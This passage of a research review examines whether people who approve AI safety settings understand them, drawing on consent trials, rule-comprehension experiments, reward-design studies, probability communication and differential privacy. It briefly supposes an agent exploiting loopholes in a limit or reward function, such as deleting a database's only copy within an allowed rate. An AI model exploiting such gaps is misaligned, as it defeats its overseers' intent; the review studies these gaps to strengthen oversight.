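An approver may need to remember how a threshold works months after signing, for example when somebody proposes to change it, but not all gains in understanding last. In a trial with 288 people who might need a kidney transplant, an app asked questions between chapters, gave extra information about wrong answers, and let people continue only once they had answered correctly. On a 31-question test straight afterwards, its users were 6.7 questions ahead of the comparison group, but on a later test the lead had fallen by about half, to 3.2.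 In one study of people with diabetes, reviewed by Talevski and colleagues, teach-back improved immediate recall but made no difference two weeks later. Kesänen and colleagues' patients, however, kept almost their whole advantage for six months (20.3 against 14.6).

Those patients may have remembered so much because of the telephone discussion, or because their own approaching surgery made them pay attention. Either way, a company can't assume that an approver who passed a check in March will still understand the setting in September. It could check again when someone proposes a change.

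There is much less evidence on whether people can apply what they have learned to new cases. In a randomised trial with 99 people who had chronic lung disease, teach-back improved inhaler technique, while the comparison group got slightly worse. Using an inhaler well takes more than reciting a leaflet, but the patients only had to perform the steps they had practised, whereas an approver has to predict something that nobody has demonstrated. Families in the Toronto registry study knew most of the facts and still misjudged who could join, which suggests that people who can recall facts can't always apply them.

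These trials also don't show that people make better decisions. In the veterans' trial, the two groups rated the quality of their decision-making about the same. Seely and colleagues told their volunteers beforehand to say yes when the student asked for consent, so their choices couldn't change. A 2013 Cochrane review, summarised in Global Family Doctor's *421 Interventions effective for promoting informed consent*, covered 65 studies and 9,021 people. Only one study tried to measure informed consent as a whole, and it had a high risk of bias.

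Studies of what happens to patients after teach-back have had conflicting results. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (Seely, Higgs and Nigh, 2022) describes a meta-analysis, based on a limited number of trials, in which teach-back at discharge cut readmissions within 30 days by 45%. It also describes two studies of people with heart failure that found no link between teach-back and readmissions, although the patients in both had learned more. Fewer readmissions would be encouraging, but patients benefit from teach-back mostly by taking the right pills at home. Approvers have to use their understanding to choose better between settings, and there is no comparable record of outcomes for that.

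### Professionals who repeat what they hear

Doctors and nurses also restate what colleagues tell them, particularly in emergencies and when one team hands a patient over to another. They resemble approvers more closely than patients do, because they are trained and rely on colleagues for facts they can't check themselves.

For *Read-back improves information transfer in simulated clinical crises* (2014), Boyd, Cumin and colleagues watched recordings of teams dealing with simulated emergencies. They noted whether anaesthetists repeated each piece of information they were given, replied in some other way, or said nothing, then compared these responses with what the anaesthetists knew. Compared with items they had said nothing about, anaesthetists were 8.27 times more likely to know items they had read back and 3.16 times more likely to know items they had replied to in some other way.

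These figures are probably odds ratios. If an anaesthetist who said nothing had a 50% chance of knowing an item, they would mean about an 89% chance after reading it back and 76% after another kind of reply. Much of the difference between saying nothing and reading back therefore also appears with other replies.

But Boyd and colleagues' study can't isolate the effect of repeating an item, because nobody told the anaesthetists which items to repeat. An anaesthetist who is listening is more likely both to repeat something and to remember it, and one who is busy with a failing airway may do neither. The results would therefore look much the same if repeating were only a sign of attention. To separate the effect of repeating from that of attention, researchers would have to assign some teams at random to read back and give the others equally long training in something else. Hospitals that introduce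 read-back together with new forms and handover training would also have trouble telling how much of any improvement came from read-back.

Even if reading back works, it mainly confirms that someone heard the message correctly. A colleague who hears "ten milligrams" and repeats it has shown that they didn't hear "two". Similarly, asking an approver to repeat the new cut-off is useful for catching slips over the number, but it tests only recall, not understanding.

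Staff also have to decide what to repeat. *Introducing standardized “readbacks” to improve patient safety in surgery*, a survey of 92 people who work in surgery, found that this was one of the hardest parts of designing a training programme. If people have to repeat everything, they will presumably start doing it without thinking. For a safety setting, the items to repeat should probably include the direction of the change and what gets worse as a result, since an approver can easily remember the number but get those wrong.

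### Whether anyone carries out the check

Staff might not follow a good procedure even if their company adopts it. O’ Sullivan, Feeney and colleagues (2021), in *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, surveyed 115 people in Ireland and the United Kingdom who take consent for medical research. Of these, 101 (88%) said they checked whether participants had understood. But 89 of the 101 said they checked by asking participants whether they had understood, which relies on self-ratings that were very unreliable in the consent surveys. Only 35 said they used teach-back.

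O'Sullivan and colleagues contrast this with an earlier analysis of 82 recorded consent conversations, nearly 83% of which contained no confirmation that the patient understood. But the two studies covered different people. The recordings came from only five cancer doctors, and the survey probably attracted staff who cared about consent, so the comparison can't show how far the surveyed staff were exaggerating.

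A 2019 study described in Seely, Higgs and Nigh's review is better evidence because it compares the same doctors' beliefs with their behaviour. Junior hospital doctors thought they used teach-back in 60% of their conversations, but they used it in 2.5%. They may have counted "Does that make sense?" as teach-back, or remembered the few times they did it properly. After training, they used it 53% of the time, so the problem was at least partly fixable.

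Lack of time is one obvious reason for skipping the check, and 40% of the staff in O'Sullivan and colleagues' survey complained of it. Their most recent consent conversation had typically lasted 20 minutes, and the 2.6 minutes from the veterans' trial would add 13% to that. The extra time matters in a crowded clinic but would be negligible in a decision about releasing an AI model, so companies have less excuse than hospitals to say they lack time for the check.

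People may also skip the check because they think they have explained things well. Talevski and colleagues cite a survey in which 75% of surgeons believed they communicated well with their patients, but only 21% of the patients were satisfied. An engineer who has worked on a filter for a year could easily make the same mistake, and may also want the approval to go through. A box marked "understanding confirmed" would only record what the engineer believed, and those junior doctors would have ticked it more than half the time. It would be safer to have someone else ask the questions and to keep the approver's actual answers.

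## Experiments on reading rules and penalties

An approver has to work out what a system will do from a short description of the rule or number that governs it. Patients in the consent trials didn't have to do quite this, but volunteers in a few robotics experiments did. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked 62 people whether written rules would guarantee that a simulated agent won a game. The average score was 45%, compared with about 50% for someone who approved every rule without reading it.

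### Would this rule make the agent win?

The game was a form of capture the flag on a grid. A blue agent had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into stationary red agents. Each rule limited where the blue agent could be at certain times, and the agent could follow any plan that obeyed the rule. Participants saw the starting positions and a rule, then chose one of three answers: every plan that obeys the rule wins, some plans that obey it lose, or no plan can obey it.

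Take an invented rule of this kind. A red agent stands in column 5 and the flag is in column 4. The rule is "Stay out of column 5 from step 0 to step 40, and be on the flag's square at some point from step 0 to step 20." In signal temporal logic, the notation Siu and colleagues used, G means "always" and F means "at some point", so the same rule looks roughly like this:

G[0,40](column ≠ 5) ∧ F[0,20](on flag)

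This rule doesn't require the agent to go home after collecting the flag, though it's easy to picture the agent doing so. An agent could satisfy the rule by picking up the flag and standing still, so the right answer is that some plans that satisfy the rule lose. Adding "and be in the home area at some point from step 21 to step 40" would fix the problem. If the flag were in column 5, no plan could satisfy the rule.

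Someone approving a limit on an AI system, such as "delete a file in no more than 1 task in 100", likewise needs to ask what an agent could do within that limit that the company would still regret. For example, the agent could delete the only copy of a customer database in that one task.

### The pull towards approval

Half of the rules in the experiment guaranteed a win, and participants judged these correctly more than half the time, but they judged the rules that allowed a loss correctly less than half the time. The low score on those rules proves little by itself, because a person guessing among three answers would be wrong two times out of three. But guessing would produce similar scores on both kinds of rule, and participants did much better on the rules that guaranteed a win. Siu and colleagues call this an *affirmation bias*, a tendency to judge a proposed rule correct whether or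 not it is.

They suspect that people looked for one plan that obeyed the rule and won, and stopped once they found it. One such plan shows that a rule can work, but a safety rule has to work for every plan it permits. Other explanations are possible, such as a general reluctance to spend effort finding faults. Whatever the cause, the errors were of the more dangerous kind, because wrongly accepting a bad setting puts it into force, while wrongly rejecting a sound one causes a delay.

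The bias would also be harder to notice in a company than in the experiment. If 19 out of 20 proposed settings are sound, an approver who signs everything will be right 95% of the time, and only the rare bad proposal would distinguish them from a colleague who read each one carefully. Some readiness to approve is reasonable when the engineers are good at their jobs, but the participants had no such reason for their bias, since they knew nothing about how often the rules would be valid.

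### Experts and plain English

Siu and colleagues tested whether people understand rules better when they aren't written as formulas. Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English text, and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the English text, but they didn't score significantly better with it or with the decision trees than with the formulas. Plain English removes unfamiliar symbols, but readers still have to think of cases like the agent that stands still with the flag. A company that rewrites its thresholds in plain English may therefore make its approvers more comfortable without making them much better at finding flaws.

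People who were more familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, tended to score higher, but the relationship was weak and experts' scores varied a lot. The 13 most familiar participants were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be much use. The expert group was small, and such experts don't usually check rules by hand in this way. Still, the company would have learned almost nothing about whether a setting was sound from an approver's confidence in it.

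Some participants also misjudged their own expertise. A few counted everyday arithmetic as knowledge of formal logic, and the researchers lowered these participants' ratings after reading their explanations.

People with formal training make this kind of mistake even on simpler questions. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied a related notation after two of them attended a robotics talk in which the speaker explained it incorrectly and nobody else seemed to notice. They tested students on a logic course and 29 researchers who already knew the notation. The questions involved putting a rule into English, turning English into a rule, or judging whether a particular sequence of events obeyed a rule. Both groups made errors, most often when writing the rule. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers about particular sequences and found that people had most difficulty with sequences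 that broke the rule, which fits the affirmation bias.

Greenman and colleagues separate a mistake, which may just be a slip, from a misconception, which is a wrong idea about how something works. A good multiple-choice question can help tell them apart if each wrong answer matches a known misconception. A child who says that 4 × 3 is 7 has probably read the multiplication sign as a plus. An approver who expects that raising the deletion penalty from 1 to 3 will cut deletions by two thirds probably thinks that deletions fall in proportion to the penalty. One who expects deletions to stop may think that any increase is enough. The company would need to explain different things to each of them.

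An earlier study that Siu and colleagues describe suggests how much the type of question matters. Students in a class on formal specification were right 89% of the time about the meaning of symbols, 79% about logical implications, and 63% about operations that a specification left incomplete. Testing them only on symbols would have overstated how well they understood specifications.

Engineers can easily overlook this because they assume that people who can read a rule will understand it. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers published between 2012 and 2022 that claimed people could interpret rules in temporal logic, but none had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

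### Making people construct examples

If people approve rules because they think of only one good plan, making them work through several plans might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested this with 55 people and a simpler game. The agent had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. Participants judged ten rules and could answer only "valid" or "invalid". The rules used words such as "always" and "eventually" instead of symbols.

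One group only judged whether each rule was valid. Two other groups first had to draw routes for the agent. They had to draw three winning routes that followed the rule before calling it valid, or one losing route that followed it before calling it invalid. For one of these two groups, the software rejected any route that broke the rule.

| Group | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the rules only | 62% | 20 minutes |
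| Drew routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing routes took people much longer, but the scores did not differ significantly. The groups were too small to rule out a useful improvement. A rough calculation from the spread of the scores suggests that the true effect of drawing routes with feedback could be anywhere from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 16.

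The routes people drew help explain why the exercise achieved so little. In the group without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the rule they were supposed to illustrate. When a rule was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn correct routes than people who rightly rejected it. Those who approved it had found three winning routes that followed the rule, but another route that followed it could still lose. Many of those who rejected it hadn't proved it invalid, because the losing route they drew broke the rule.

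An approver who asks to see three examples of a filter working well could make the same mistake. Asking for one example of it failing would be better. One of Hurley and colleagues' participants took this approach, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and then checking whether the rule would stop it. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could also search for borderline cases and show them to the person checking the rule.

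They did not reproduce the affirmation bias. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid rules. The design may have hidden the bias, because two of the groups needed three routes to approve a rule but only one to reject it, which made rejection less work. Alternatively, the bias may depend on the game or the number of answers. The evidence for the bias is reasonably good but not overwhelming.

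Confidence was again a poor guide to whether people were right. No group was significantly more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. People with more science and engineering experience were more confident, and this link was stronger for wrong answers than for right ones.

### Is 65% better than 45%?

Participants in Hurley and colleagues' study averaged 65% overall, 20 percentage points higher than those in Siu and colleagues' study. Most of that gap disappears after adjusting for the number of possible answers.

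| | Siu and colleagues | Hurley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Average score | 45% | 65% |
| Score from guessing evenly | 33% | 50% |
| Points above guessing | 12 | 15 |
| Rules judged per person | 30 | 10 |
| Symbols per rule | 17–49 | 43–97 |

The later group still looks somewhat better after adjusting for guessing. It covered 30% of the distance from chance to a perfect score, compared with 18% for the earlier group. But the studies also scored answers differently. Someone who rejected a bad rule for the wrong reason ("no plan can obey it") got no credit in the first study but would have been marked correct in the second. Hurley and colleagues also excluded eight people who had given up on the task, which probably raised the average, but their rules were longer. These differences make it impossible to tell whether the second group understood the rules any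 better.

Either result would be alarming in a person who approves safety settings, but the percentages shouldn't be applied directly to approvers. Most participants were members of the public who had just learned the notation and spent at most a few minutes on each rule. An approver can take a week, ask the engineers and order a simulation. But real settings are much harder to reason about than a small grid with red players that never move. The types of error are more likely to carry over than the rates, since trained people made some of the same errors.

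### Rewards that look sensible one at a time

A rule forbids a behaviour, but a penalty only makes it less rewarding, so a reader has to work out what else the agent could do and compare the total rewards. Even experts often get this wrong when they write reward functions. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 experienced practitioners to train the best agent they could for the game of food and water that Muslimani and colleagues later used. The agent's goal is to spend as little time hungry as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. In 53% of cases, an agent that had perfectly learned the expert's reward function would have behaved in a way the expert didn't intend.

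The experts tended to judge each situation separately and give better situations higher rewards, but the agent adds up its rewards over time. Suppose a designer gives 1 point for each step when the agent is fed, 0.5 for each step when it's hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for each step when it's both hungry and thirsty. That is a sensible ranking. We can compare two plans over 20 steps, using invented but plausible numbers.

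| Plan | Steps fed | Steps hungry, not thirsty | Steps hungry and thirsty | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay beside the water | 0 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Go back and forth for food | 7 | 5 | 8 | 9.5 |

The agent earns the most reward by staying beside the water and never eating. If the middle reward were 0.1 instead of 0.5, staying there would earn 2 and looking for food would earn 7.5, so the agent would eat. The three situations rank the same in both cases, so an approver could check that every reward and penalty pointed in the right direction and still approve an agent that starves.

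Booth and colleagues found a second problem that reading the formula can't reveal. A reward function that worked well with one learning algorithm, or one setting of it, often worked badly with another, and 68% of the experts had overfitted theirs to the algorithm or settings they chose. So a penalty weight could stop working after approval because an engineer changed the learning rate. The right answer to some prediction questions is "we'd have to run it again", and a comprehension check should give credit for it.

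In Booth and colleagues' survey of 24 experts, 92% had used trial and error to design their latest reward function. Trial and error is a sensible way to find a value that works, but the engineer may not be able to explain why it works. Booth (2024), in *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment*, suggests that people would learn more about an agent if they also saw counterexamples of how it could have behaved. For a penalty, that could mean showing the approver what the agent does at values of 1, 3 and 5, instead of only at the proposed value.

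### Knowing the numbers and knowing the behaviour

The right way to test an approver's understanding of a reward function depends on what the company wants them to know. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, proposed four tests, in which people describe the reward function in their own words, pick out the features that matter in it, choose which of several behaviours it favours, or demonstrate the best behaviour themselves. The first two test whether people understand the formula itself, and the other two test whether they understand what behaviour follows from it.

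*Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) tested measures of this kind on people and found that they fell into two groups. One group measured whether a person had the right features and weights in mind, and the other measured whether they expected the right behaviour. These abilities are partly separate, so an approver could know the size of the deletion penalty and still not expect the deletions.

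*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) used one test from each group. In the first task, 51 people saw simplified maps of a grid in which each square carried a reward, then ranked features by importance and drew the best route. The more the maps distorted the rewards, the worse people did on both tests. In a second task, with 47 people and rewards attached to colours, better explanations improved the rankings but had no detectable effect on the routes. The researchers attribute this to the more complicated pictures. Clearer information about the rewards therefore didn't reliably improve people's predictions of behaviour.

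Their score for a demonstration compares the reward a person's route would earn with the best and worst possible:

score = 1 − (best − person's) / (best − worst)

This is a fair measure of how much reward someone would lose, but a poor one for safety. In the file-deletion example with a penalty of 3, the shortcut is worth 7, the safe method 6, and the worst possible result, deleting a file without finishing the task, −3. An approver who wrongly predicts the safe method loses 1 point out of a range of 10, and so scores 0.9 despite being wrong about the only thing the company needed them to know. Near a switch point, two very different behaviours earn almost the same reward, so a check should mark whether the approver predicted the right behaviour.

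The format of an explanation also affects how well people understand it. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reports that people found reward functions harder to understand and more tiring when they had more features. Showing the rewards directly worked well at every level of complexity. Grouping related features was next best, and it reduced the workload when there were many. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, an experiment with 124 non-experts, tested two visual aids for following an agent in a strategy game. One highlighted what influenced the agent's choices, and the other showed the rewards it predicted. Only people who saw both aids understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. Approvers should probably see the actual weights, a summary, and something that shows the resulting behaviour.

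### A score for how well a formula fits

The score that helped the 11 practitioners in Muslimani and colleagues' 2025 study to choose better reward functions is called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It takes every pair of outcomes that an expert has ranked and checks whether the formula puts them in the same order. If there are no ties,

score = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

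so 1 means complete agreement and −1 means that every pair is reversed.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the score with a self-driving car that can arrive safely (worth 10), stay parked (0) or crash (−50). An expert would rank the outcomes in the same order as these values, so all three pairs of outcomes match and the score is 3/3 = 1.

Now add a car that arrives safely nine times in ten and crashes the other time. Its average reward is

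0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4

The formula therefore ranks this car above a parked one, which most people would not do. Of the six pairs there are now, five agree and one doesn't, so the score falls to (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. The reward function hasn't changed. Its earlier score was perfect only because no pair had included a risky driver.

The score is also easy to misread, because 0.67 means that 83% of the pairs agree and 0 means that half of them do. It also doesn't measure how close a penalty is to working. Parking beats the risky car only if the crash penalty is above 90, so raising the penalty from 50 to 80 leaves the score at 0.67, while raising it to 91 takes the score to 1. The score jumps in the same way when the deletion penalty passes its switch point.

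The ranking therefore has to include the cases that matter. Muslimani and colleagues recommend comparing very different kinds of behaviour, and in their game, 12 recordings gave much the same scores as 1,200. But the game used a 4 × 4 grid, where few kinds of mistake are possible. Their "expert" ranking also came from the game's measure of success, so it couldn't be wrong, whereas a real expert might forget the risky driver or rank it badly.

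### Tuning eight weights

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 other practitioners, all with advanced degrees, a harder task than choosing between two finished formulas. They had to set eight reward weights from scratch so that a simulated spacecraft would learn to land between two flags. For each pair of recorded landings, everyone could see how much reward their weights gave each landing and which one an expert preferred. Six of them also saw the alignment score, updated after every change to the weights.

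Spacecraft trained with the six aided participants' weights landed on the pad 63% of the time, against 20% for the other five. The difference was only just statistically significant. The 20% average had a standard error of 20 points, which is possible with five people only if one person's weights worked nearly every time and the other four people's hardly ever did. If one more person's weights had worked, the group's average would have been about 40%. The result still suggests that the score helps, but it is weak evidence of how much.

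The unaided participants changed their weights 50 times on average, compared with 44 times for the aided group, and could have counted for themselves the pairs that agreed with the expert. Most still ended up with weights that failed. An approver with an hour to look at eight such numbers in a table is unlikely to spot the problem by reading, even with a doctorate in the subject.

### Does the score help people understand or do the work for them?

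Participants in the 2025 study thought the score had improved their understanding, and for some it may have. A person who sees the score drop after adding the risky driver could work out why and learn something about crash penalties. Those who also saw a chart of where the two rankings differed said it helped them understand what each formula favoured. But a person can choose the formula with the higher score without any of this understanding, just by seeing which number is larger.

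In the 2026 study, Muslimani and colleagues also wrote a program that set the weights automatically by maximising a version of the score. Its spacecraft landed on the pad 70% of the time, about as often as those of the participants who had used the score. Because the program did this without understanding spacecraft or what the expert wanted, a person who finds good weights by following the score hasn't shown that they understand these things either.

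A company that wants good settings has a strong argument for not caring much how the approver arrives at them, as long as the score is right. But if the expert never compared the risky driver with the parked car, a formula that rewards dangerous driving gets a perfect score, and only an approver who understands what the score leaves out will object. To test for this understanding, the company could ask the approver about a new case without showing the score, or ask them to name an outcome that would change the score.

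The approver could also do more good by checking the ranking than by studying the weights. An executive can answer the question "Should the car stay parked, or go if it will crash one time in ten?", and that decision about risk is arguably theirs to make. Engineers can then look for a crash penalty that is consistent with the answer, and look again whenever another reward changes.

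## Experiments on reading risk figures and thresholds

Much of what an approver reads about a safety setting is probabilities, such as a detection rate or the chance of an accident. Doctors work with probabilities throughout their careers, so studying them is a useful test of whether training and practice are enough. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 553 primary-care practitioners in the United States, nine in ten of them doctors. One question described a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test that catches every case but also wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. The practitioners had to estimate how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease.

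Out of 1,000 people, one has the disease and tests positive. About 50 of the other 999 also test positive, so the chance is

1 / (1 + 50) ≈ 2%

The median answer was 95%, and at least three quarters of the respondents said 95% or more. They apparently confused the share of healthy people who test negative with the share of positive results that are correct. Readers could easily make a similar mistake with the misuse filter's 90% detection rate.

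The survey also asked about a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms of breast cancer and no particular risk factors. The median respondent put her chance of having it at 5% before any test and 50% after a positive mammogram. The research literature gives 0.2–0.3% and 3–9%. A positive mammogram multiplies the odds of cancer by 13 to 33. With a multiplier of 20, a 5% chance rises to about 51%, and a 0.25% chance rises to about 5%. The typical respondent therefore had a fair idea of how much a positive mammogram means, and went wrong mostly by overestimating how common the disease is. A company would need to give the base rate to an approver who lacks it, and show an approver who has it but misapplies it how to use it.

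Experience didn't help much. Fully qualified doctors and doctors still in training gave the same median answer, 95%, to the question about the invented disease. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 family physicians with an average of 17 years in the profession put the chance of breast cancer before testing at 10%, although the evidence-based figure was 0.2%. Doctors can treat patients well without thinking in percentages, as some in Morgan and colleagues' survey apparently do, but an approver who has to choose between two cut-offs can't avoid the numbers as easily.

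### Counting people instead of percentages

The calculation with 1 and 50 people uses *natural frequencies*, which are counts taken from a single starting group. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* gives a well-known example. Out of 10,000 women, 100 have breast cancer, and 80 of those 100 have a positive mammogram. So do 950 of the 9,900 women without cancer. The share of positive results that are right is 80 out of 1,030, or 7.8%. With percentages, the reader has to work out

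(1% × 80%) / (1% × 80% + 99% × 9.6%)

The counts already include the rarity of the disease, so the reader can't forget it and needs only one addition and one division.

*Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs in which presenting figures as counts raised the share of correct answers from 4% to 24%. Medical students gained more from counts in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*. *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* also tested tree diagrams, which split the starting group into branches.

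| People and format | Correct with percentages | Correct with counts |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | 4% | 24% |
| Medical students, average of four tasks | 7% | 45% |
| Tree experiment, text only | 6% | 42% |
| Tree experiment, diagram only | 22% | 60% |

Counts therefore added 20 to 38 percentage points, and a tree added another 16 to 18. People were also faster with a tree of counts, taking a median of 2 minutes 56 seconds per problem, compared with 4 minutes 36 seconds with text.

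Even so, three quarters of the people in the meta-analysis got the answer wrong when given counts. Weber and colleagues found that many of these people convert the counts back into percentages, then get stuck on the harder calculation. They suggest that people fall back on a method they already know. A technically trained approver might be especially tempted to do this, though nobody seems to have tested it.

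The finished result, "80 of every 1,030 alarms are right", is probably the best thing for a briefing to give somebody who has to decide, but it holds for only one set of conditions. *Measuring people's covariational reasoning in Bayesian situations* treats calculating a single answer as only one aspect of this kind of reasoning. Its example is a breathalyser that detects 90% of drunk drivers and wrongly flags 50% of sober ones, when 10% of drivers are drunk. A positive result is then right 16.7% of the time. Making the device catch every drunk driver would raise that figure only to 18%, while halving its false alarms would raise it to 29%.

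An approver faces a choice like this one whenever engineers offer two ways to improve a filter. The percentages in the table come from problems with fixed numbers, so they don't show how much it helps to use counts when predicting the effect of a change. Counts may well help, since it's easy to redraw a tree with new numbers, but people have to think of doing so.

### What "unlikely" means

Companies often describe risks in words instead of numbers. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviewed 24 studies in which people put numbers on a total of 145 expressions. "Rare" averaged 10% and "very likely" 84%, but the answers varied widely within and between studies. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* gives the example of one person who takes "likely" to mean at least 50% and another who takes it to mean at least 75%. Many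 studies find that each person uses such words fairly consistently, although others dispute this. If people are consistent, two approvers could agree for years that a risk is "unlikely" without noticing that they mean different things.

Professional background makes some difference to how people read probability words. In *Words and numbers*, 129 medical students and 68 journalism students placed expressions on a scale from 0 to 10. Both groups gave "unlikely" a median of 2 and "likely" a median of 8. But the median for "probably" was 8 among medical students and 7 among journalism students, a quarter of whom put it at 5 or lower. Medical students disagreed with each other most about "a chance", which a quarter of them put at 3 or lower and half at 5 or higher.

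The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes official definitions of its probability terms, but giving readers the table of definitions helped only slightly in experiments reviewed in the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. The numbers readers gave for the terms matched the official ones poorly, and some readings even reversed the order of the terms. Readers also took high probabilities to be lower than the scientists meant and low ones to be higher.

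The experiment in *Verbal probabilities* had more encouraging results. It compared people's readings of seven phrases with the official scale for American intelligence reports, and the two matched reasonably well overall. The match was almost perfect for "roughly even chance" and weaker for "likely" and "unlikely". People who were better with numbers came somewhat closer to the official scale, but the correlation was only 0.25.

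The labels in AI companies' safety frameworks are probably harder to interpret than these phrases. A "low" risk of catastrophe could mean 1 in 100 to one approver and 1 in 100,000 to another. They may also be thinking of different time periods or have different ideas of what counts as a catastrophe. The health review reported mild and severe outcomes separately because the same word may suggest a different probability when the outcome is worse. In OpenAI's framework, "Critical" marks a level of capability, but an approver could easily take it to mean that disaster is probable.

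The tendency to read probability phrases as closer to 50% than intended also matters more when the real numbers are tiny. If staff use "very unlikely" for a risk of 1 in 10,000 and the approver takes it to mean 1 in 10, their estimates differ by a factor of 1,000. This mistake would make the approver too cautious, but the same tendency would lead them to underestimate a danger that staff call "almost certain".

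It would help to print a numerical range beside the word "low" every time it appears, along with the event and the period it covers. If staff have no defensible number because nobody has measured the risk, approvers could each write down privately what they take "low" to mean, then compare answers. This would show whether they were agreeing to the same thing, though not what the true risk is.

### Epsilon, an abstract setting for privacy

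The closest well-studied parallel to a safety setting comes from data protection. An organisation may want to publish statistics about a group without revealing anything much about any one member. With *differential privacy*, it adds random noise so that the published figures would be nearly as likely if any one person's record were missing. The setting ε (epsilon) determines how near "nearly" is. For any possible result, and any two datasets that differ by one record,

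probability with one dataset ≤ e^ε × probability with the other

Raising ε makes the statistics more accurate but weakens privacy. Like a penalty weight, ε has no natural unit and its effects aren't proportional. Doubling it from 2 to 4 raises the permitted factor from about 7 to about 55. Specialists call ε the "privacy budget", which an approver could easily misread because a bigger budget means less privacy.

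Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023), in *What Are the Chances?*, tested ways of explaining ε on 963 people recruited online in the United States. Participants imagined that their employer had asked whether their manager supported them adequately. They wanted to say no but feared retaliation. The company would send the manager only a noisy count of the "no" answers. In the worst case, which the researchers used, the manager already knows that everyone else will say yes and only has to guess whether the true count is 0 or 1. The manager guesses 1 if the noisy count is above one half. With the kind of noise in the study, an employee who says no gets caught with probability

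1 − e^(−ε/2) / 2

This gives the following odds, which the researchers showed to participants.

| ε | Reports out of 100 that give the impression of a "no", if the employee said no | The same, if the employee didn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 61 | 39 |
| 2 | 82 | 18 |
| 4 | 93 | 7 |

Some participants read the two odds in words. Others read the same words beside a picture with 100 icons. A third group saw ten sample reports, five for each choice, with noisy counts that could be fractions or negative. Two comparison groups had either no privacy protection or an existing description of differential privacy that left out ε.

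To test understanding, the researchers asked whether the manager was more likely to suspect a "no" if the employee gave one, and whether the manager was more than twice as likely to. The correct answer to the second question is no for the two smaller settings of ε and yes for the two larger ones.

People scored far better with the odds formats than with the sample reports. The odds of getting a higher score were 4.7 times as great with words and 7.6 times as great with words and icons. If half the people who saw sample reports reached a given score, about 82% of those who saw words and 88% of those who saw words and icons would reach it. People who saw sample reports did worse even than those who saw the scenario without privacy protection. They had to infer a pattern from ten random numbers, and one wrote that they wanted to know the chances of the manager getting a higher number.

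However, none of the three formats significantly increased participants' confidence that they understood the protection, compared with the description that never mentioned ε. Men were more confident than other participants, and people with the most education were less confident.

The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because someone who has just read "61" and "39" can see which is larger and whether it is more than double. Each participant saw only one value of ε, so nobody had to predict the effect of another. The experiment gives good evidence that odds help people understand what a setting means, but it doesn't show that they can predict the effect of changing it.

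### People who choose epsilon

The employees in that scenario only decided whether to answer, but Zhu and Castro Fernandez (2023), in *Within-Dataset Disclosure Risk for Differential Privacy*, asked people to choose ε themselves. They recruited 100 people with degrees and a background in computing or mathematics and gave them a short tutorial and then a quiz. Only 56 passed, even though the tutorial's main point was that a larger ε means less noise. Some of the others may just have been careless, since this was a paid online task with a single attempt.

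The participants who passed chose ε for two sets of statistics, on a scale from 0.5 to 5. All saw how accurate the results would be at each value, and about half (27) also saw a chart of how much the disclosure risk differed between the least and most exposed people in the data. For each set, 19 of these 27 chose 1.5 or 2, while the choices of those without the chart varied much more. Participants who said they already knew about differential privacy didn't choose more consistently than the rest.

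Zhu and Castro Fernandez treat consistency as a sign that the chart helped. Correct answers would be a stronger sign, because a chart whose bars shrink noticeably at a certain point could lead everyone to the same value whether or not they understood it. A later group of 20 saw the same risks as histograms, and for one set of statistics, eight of them chose 3.5 or more. The researchers suggest that the histograms showed most people at low risk, which may have made the exposed minority seem less important, though some participants may have found histograms hard to read. If the first explanation is right, the choice of chart affected how much protection the most exposed people got.

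Working with a tool reveals other misunderstandings. In *Don't Look at the Data!* (2023), 19 researchers and data archivists who had worked with sensitive data, but had little or no experience with differential privacy, tried a prototype for releasing differentially private statistics. They understood that spending more of the privacy budget on one statistic makes it more accurate. But one participant, who thought income was especially sensitive, entered too wide a range of incomes to try to hide the true values. This would have made the results less accurate without improving privacy, because only the privacy parameters control the privacy loss. Another participant said they would keep the default values anyway.

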